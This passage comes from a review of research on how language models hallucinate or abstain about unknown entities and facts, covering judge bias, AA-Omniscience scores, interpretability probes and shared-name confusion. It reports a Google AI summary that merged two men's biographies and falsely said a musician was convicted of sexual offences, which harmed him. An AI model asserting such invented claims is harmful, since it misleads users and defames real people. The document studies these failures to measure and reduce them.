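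To measure over-abstention, researchers have to find out whether the model could have answered the questions where it abstained. They can tell it to guess on those questions and count how many guesses are right. Sampling several answers to each question, as in abstention training, gives a less noisy estimate.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to sort wrong answers. They ask each question in different wordings that add no hints. If any wording produces the correct answer, they conclude that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. If every wording produces a confident wrong answer, the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. About ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as thirty.

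This distinction is useful for rare real entities because only the second kind of error suggests that the model lacks the fact. However, the rule also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, as the loosest cut-off in abstention training does. In the study, when rewording a question could fix a wrong answer, typically only 13 to 17 percent of the wordings produced a correct one, and some of those correct answers may have been luck.

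Kim and colleagues also argue that researchers should count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model expresses no doubt. Of the papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. When they retested 14 published methods, the detectors flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore score well mostly by finding replies in which the model has already warned the user. For the errors that no wording could correct, signals from inside the model were more informative than its output, which gives some support for using probes on unknown entities.

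Replies counted as abstentions can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found false or invented claims about related things in 11 of them. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B answered that there was no well-known event of that name, but then described a plane grounded by a train derailment near Atlanta, which the researchers marked as a hallucination. Graders should check such details separately, since an admission of ignorance may lead a user to trust the rest of the reply more.

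Safety refusals also need their own category. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how such refusals complicated tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting these refusals as abstentions would make the model seem unusually aware of gaps in its knowledge.

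### How far to trust the judge

Large tests need a language model to grade the replies, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers check the judge on a sample graded by people, but even a fairly accurate judge can distort low hallucination rates. Suppose a share $h$ of replies are hallucinations, and the judge recognizes a share $s$ of hallucinations and a share $q$ of abstentions. The rate it reports is

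$$h_{\text{reported}} = hs + (1-h)(1-q)$$

The judge in *AbstentionBench*, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of reply, a true hallucination rate of 5 percent would appear as 15.8 percent. A perfect model would appear to hallucinate 12 percent of the time. At 50 percent the errors cancel, so the same judge can work well for poor models and badly for good ones. If researchers know $s$ and $q$, they can correct the estimate:

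$$h = \frac{h_{\text{reported}} - (1-q)}{s + q - 1}$$

They should therefore report the judge's accuracy separately for abstentions and for answers, and measure it on replies from each model they compare.

The larger judge in *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 70B, was 96.7 percent accurate at recognizing abstentions. *PhantomBench* compared its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four people who labelled the same 120 replies. For each person in turn, the judge agreed with the other three about as well as that person did, after it was given some leeway for costing less than a human grader. This shows that the judge can reasonably replace a human grader, but human graders also disagree with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own replies.

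### Hard facts in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of whether models abstain. It consists of difficult questions about law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. One question requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. A model may know what coal coke is and still not know this number. The test therefore mostly measures how models handle missing facts, whether or not they know the subject, and does not directly test unknown entities.

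Models answer without a search tool, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grader marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the shares of these four grades, then

$$\text{net score} = 100\,(c-i), \qquad \text{accuracy} = c, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score deducts one point for an error, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. *HalluLens* instead divides wrong answers by the number of questions attempted.

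In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, replaced it with version 1.1. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and all 600 that it had published, and it added new ones. It says scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

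Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79 percent accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12 percent of its answers are wrong. The other 21 percent of its responses were not fully right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51 to 63 percent. The lowest published hallucination rate is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

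| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum reasoning | 79% | 67 | about 57% (calculated) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | at most about 66% (calculated) | 64 or less | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is at most about 66 percent. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, so Gemini 4 Carbon scores no more than 64. With its hallucination rate of 4 percent, a higher accuracy would put it above that score. Fable 5.2 therefore answers considerably more questions correctly, while Gemini 4 Carbon is much more likely to abstain when it can't answer correctly.

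A user who worries about errors might still prefer Gemini. If its accuracy were 60 percent, it would answer about 1.6 percent of questions wrongly, compared with 12 percent for Fable. Gemini would then outscore Fable only if the penalty for an error were more than about 1.8 points.

Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate is enough to judge a model on its own. A model that always abstains scores zero on both, and in the original November 2025 test, a net score of zero would have ranked fourth out of 36 models. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, now has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 percent, but this doesn't make it a good source of facts.

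The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and 10 percent wrongly, and abstains on 30 percent. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 percent. If it then learns the answers to two thirds of the questions it abstained on, it gets 80 percent right and its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50 percent, although it makes no more errors. Part of Fable 5.2's high rate comes from this effect, because the model leaves few questions unanswered.

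The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 improved by 7 points over Opus 4.8 on this test, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent. The site attributed the rise to Opus 5 answering more often when uncertain. A reader needs the share of wrong answers among all questions to separate the effect of answering more often from the effect of learning more.

Some scores also reflect the answers of more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions. The current results for Fable 5.2 are also labeled "Default Fallback". Such scores are a fair measure of what a user would experience, but a weaker measure of Fable's own knowledge.

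Even so, models have improved a lot over the past year. In the original test, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best score was 4.8. The lowest hallucination rate among the leading models was 26 percent. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the rise to 67 probably understates the improvement.

Leaked questions probably don't explain the rise so far. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private, and when it launched version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. Models had little chance to train on the new public questions before then, so this mainly shows that the two sets were equally difficult. If later models do noticeably better on the public questions, that will suggest the questions have entered their training data.

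## Familiar names with unknown facts

A model may recognize a name but lack the fact the user wants, such as who LeBron James's first dentist was. Shared names and fictional places cause similar problems.

### The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known but has also written papers, including the study itself, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

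For Batson, Haiku kept its default of not answering. Features for unknown names were active, and the "known answer" features that had been active for Michael Jordan were all inactive. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku invented an answer, and the effect grew as they raised the activity further. For Karpathy, several of these features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lowering their activity substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features, and Haiku eventually abstained.

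The two experiments change the same features in opposite directions, and both support the idea that recognizing Karpathy's name kept Haiku from declining to answer. Once Haiku was going to answer, a famous paper from Karpathy's field was a plausible guess. But the features do not separate right answers from wrong ones, since lowering them for Michael Jordan also made Haiku sound unsure, although it knows his sport. The experiments also cover only one hallucinated citation, so they don't show how often hallucinations arise this way.

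### Questions that are easy to answer without knowledge

Whether a model abstains also depends on which attribute the user asks about. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose that some attributes are easy to guess because of how models represent them. They build on earlier findings that a single formula can approximate certain relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country. The formula turns the hidden state $s$ for the subject (the landmark) into an estimate $\hat{o}$ of the hidden state for the object (the country):

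$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every landmark. Lu and colleagues fitted them to three quarters of a set of real examples and tested them on the rest. Their measure of linearity is the average improvement in cosine similarity:

$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

The improvement in similarity is 0.94 for a landmark's country but only 0.62 for a company's chief executive. An improvement of 0.94 results, for example, if the estimate has a similarity of 0.96 to the true country's hidden state and the landmark's own hidden state has a similarity of 0.02.

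The formula gives a result for any input, including the hidden state of a landmark that does not exist. If the model works similarly, it will still map an invented landmark to the region where countries lie, much as a closed-set classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes. No comparable formula maps a company to its chief executive, so the model has to learn each pair. Lu and colleagues therefore expected more hallucinations for linear relations and more abstention for the others.

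Lu and colleagues tested this with SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about invented subjects, with 200 for each of 15 relations. When asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered "United States". When asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems, one answered "Golan Vekstein", so models can still hallucinate when a relation is less linear. For each model, the researchers then correlated hallucination rate with linearity across the 15 relations. The table also shows how the average hallucination rate changed with the instructions.

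| Model | Correlation with linearity | Hallucinations, told to answer in a short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The correlations come from the runs with the short-phrase instruction. Without any instruction, the correlations were similar for three of the models, but Llama hallucinated too rarely for a meaningful result. Every subject in SyntHal is invented, so the test cannot measure over-abstention. The apparently simple solution in the last column may therefore also make models decline questions they could answer.

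The correlations do not prove the proposed cause. There are only 15 relations, and they differ in more than linearity, since some have far fewer common answers than others. A model that guesses "United States" for a landmark might be right, but no chief executive is a good guess for an unknown company. Lu and colleagues controlled for how widely the correct answers spread in real data to try to separate the two explanations. Linearity still predicted hallucination with most measures of this spread, but with one of them, the effective number of answers, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.09$).

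Lu and colleagues also measured linearity only on real subjects, so it is unclear whether the models apply anything like the formula to Tedoso Hall. They acknowledge that showing causation would require changing the hidden states while a model answers. The correlation is still useful for prediction. For example, a developer could require stronger evidence before a model answers a question about a country than before it names a chief executive.

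When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were right more often for linear relations, but their wrong answers were also more often of the right kind. The correlation between linearity and plausibility was 0.75 to 0.82. For example, one model said that Nike developed the iISO flash shoe, which is a camera part. The answer is wrong, but Nike is a company that makes products. The father of a person is a less linear relation. When asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, a model answered "Salomon Menuhin", and the study found no publicly known person of that name. The Nike error is harder to catch, because a reader can more easily check that a person does not exist than that a real company did not make a certain product.

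### People who share a name

One of the made-up people in the study of relational linearity is called Emily Brown, a name many real people have. A model can be familiar with a name but not with the person the user means.

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, lost a concert in December 2025 because an AI-generated summary in Google's search results falsely said he had been convicted of sexual offences. The summary had mixed his biography with that of another man named MacIsaac, according to a Globe and Mail report in the AI Incident Database. MacIsaac said Google had apologized, the Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported. He sued Google for defamation in 2026 but ended the lawsuit that August, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

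ChatGPT's story about Holmen seems to have had no source, but the claims about MacIsaac came from online articles about someone else, so searching the web did not help. Checking that each article gave MacIsaac's full name might have prevented this mistake, but it would not distinguish two people with the same full name.

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested that harder case with 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave five models Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography. A Llama 2 model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a man in American football. A common metric that checks each claim separately gave this biography 100 percent because Wikipedia supports every claim in it for at least one Dick Hanley.

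Chiang and Lee's metric groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against one person's page. When human graders applied it, two of the open models scored 8 to 16 percent lower than they did on the common metric. ChatGPT mixed people up much less. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but checking claims one at a time still has the same flaw.

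A model can also choose the wrong meaning of a name when it has no search results. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that can refer either to a company or to something else, such as Amazon, Tesla and Boeing. They first confirmed that each model could describe both meanings, then asked questions that fit only one, such as when Boeing was born. The models chose the right meaning 85 percent of the time when it was the one they generally preferred, and 75 percent when it was not. Stating the type, as in "the person Boeing", raised these figures to 99 and 85 percent.

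Models usually preferred the meaning that was more popular on Wikipedia. No model gave a person's birth date for "Boeing" alone, but models did for "Tesla" and "Disney", whose namesakes are more famous than the companies. They made these errors even though they had learned about both the person and the company. A model probably makes this mistake more often when it has learned only about the famous bearer of a name, as when a question is about a private person named Michael Jordan.

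The word order of a question can determine whether a detector can recognize that a familiar name refers to an unfamiliar person. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so the hidden state at the end of the name can reflect the word "dentist" in "my dentist, Michael Jordan" but not in "Michael Jordan, my dentist". A probe that examines only the end of the name will treat the second version like any mention of the basketball player, so probing the end of the question is safer.

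### Familiar places that do not exist

Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is a familiar but fictional place. A model should be able to answer a question about who lives there, but a question about the city's last census has no true answer. A familiarity probe would probably give both questions a high score.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, estimated how familiar 21 models were with statements about real, fictional and invented things. The fictional statements included "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The invented ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", were about things unlikely to appear in any model's training data. They estimated familiarity from the probability of the words that complete each statement. On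 average, statements about real things ranked as most familiar, even false ones, followed by fictional statements and then invented ones.

This is consistent with models treating Bikini Bottom as familiar. But the invented statements also end in invented words. "Jamoates" would be unlikely after any city's name, so the low ranking may have little to do with Norminsk.

In a second, more informative experiment, Dies and colleagues showed the models 100 fictional or invented statements, then asked whether a true statement was correct. For statements about the locations of real cities, the models typically gave up 51 to 53 percent of their correct judgments after seeing statements about invented places, depending on the set, compared with 27 percent after statements about fictional places.

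The study measured how stable the models' judgments were, not whether they abstained. It supports testing fictional entities separately from invented ones. An abstention test could ask about both the story and the real world, for example "Who lives in Bikini Bottom?" and "What was the population of Bikini Bottom in 2020?" A model that declined to answer the first would be over-abstaining, and a model that gave a number for the second would be hallucinating unless the number came from the cartoon.

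### Estimating knowledge of one fact

An entity-level score is the same for every question about an entity, so it cannot distinguish a question about LeBron James's birth date from one about his dentist's name. A fact-level score also depends on the requested attribute. One example is the latent that Ferrando and colleagues measured at the end of the question.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes for this purpose. They collected about four facts for each of 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs. They labeled each fact by where the tokens of the correct answer ranked among all the tokens the model could produce next. A fact counted as known if more of these tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30 percent, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. For the smaller Gemma 2 model, 1,865 of the entities (51 percent)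 had at least one known and one forgotten fact.

The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Its average AUROC on new facts was 0.90 for both Gemma 2 models. For Pythia, an older open model family, it was between 0.84 and 0.86 for models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, but only 0.55 for the model with 70 million.

These figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. The labels are lenient, since a fact can count as known even if the model ranks the right token 400th and would answer with something else. And an entity-level score could do nearly as well on the same data. Suppose that half of the facts about each partly known entity are known, and that the remaining entities split evenly between fully known and fully forgotten. A perfect entity-level score would then fail only when it compared facts about two partly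 known entities, which it would rank at random. About half of the known facts and half of the forgotten ones belong to such entities, so this happens in about a quarter of the comparisons, and the AUROC would be

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.51^2 \approx 0.87$$

An AUROC of 0.90 doesn't show that the probe uses information about the particular fact, though it may well do so, since no real entity-level score is perfect. A stricter test would compare known and forgotten facts about the same entity.

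In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers into two kinds. If a model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a name it has learned nothing about, the answer hardly depends on who she is. If it gives Chicago as the birthplace of Barack Obama, the answer comes from a real association, because the two names often occur together. To measure how much an answer depended on the name, they blocked attention to the name's tokens and recorded how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and otherwise as "unassociated".

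The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detect when a model answers without using what it has learned about the name. They do much worse when the model uses something true but irrelevant, as Haiku probably did with Karpathy. This is partly true by definition, because Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors that depend on the name as much as correct answers do. That would explain the result for attention, but not why the answer's probability and the last hidden state also separated associated errors from correct answers poorly.

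Associated errors made up only 16 percent of Llama's wrong answers overall, but they were more common for popular subjects. In the bottom third of the popularity range, 94 percent of all answers were unassociated errors and 1 percent were associated errors. In the top third, the shares were 34 and 14 percent. Familiarity is therefore less useful as a warning for the entities that people probably ask about most.

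Training the model to abstain had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly and 1,000 that had led to unassociated errors, training it to abstain on the second group. On new questions, it abstained on 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors, but on only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent for questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still abstained on only 33 percent of the questions that had led to them.

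These results are compatible with those of Tamoyan and colleagues. Most of the errors in Cheang's data were the easier kind, and the same is probably true of the forgotten facts in Tamoyan's. When Cheang and colleagues mixed both kinds, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Both studies used short factual statements and fairly small models, so larger models may encode more about individual facts.

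### Pairs of entity and attribute

Recognizing an entity is only the first step for a language model, whereas an image classifier's task ends when it recognizes a dog. What a language model knows often depends on both the entity and the attribute, so it may know one fact about a person but not another. The table shows how this might look for three people.

| Person | Sport | Birth date | First dentist |
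|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | known | known | unknown |
| A real but obscure player | known | unknown | unknown |
| Wilson Brown (invented) | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A detector for unknown entities gives each entity a single label, known or unknown. This works for Wilson Brown, but either label leads to mistakes about the obscure player. If users asked ten questions about him and the model could answer four correctly, labelling him known would allow six hallucinations, and labelling him unknown would cause four over-abstentions.

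The unknown pairs are also harder to notice than unknown classes. A raccoon has features that a dog lacks, even if a classifier has not learned to use them. In "Who was LeBron James's first dentist?", the name and the idea of a dentist are both familiar. Only the link between them is missing, and the model may fill the gap with an association it learned for some other reason.
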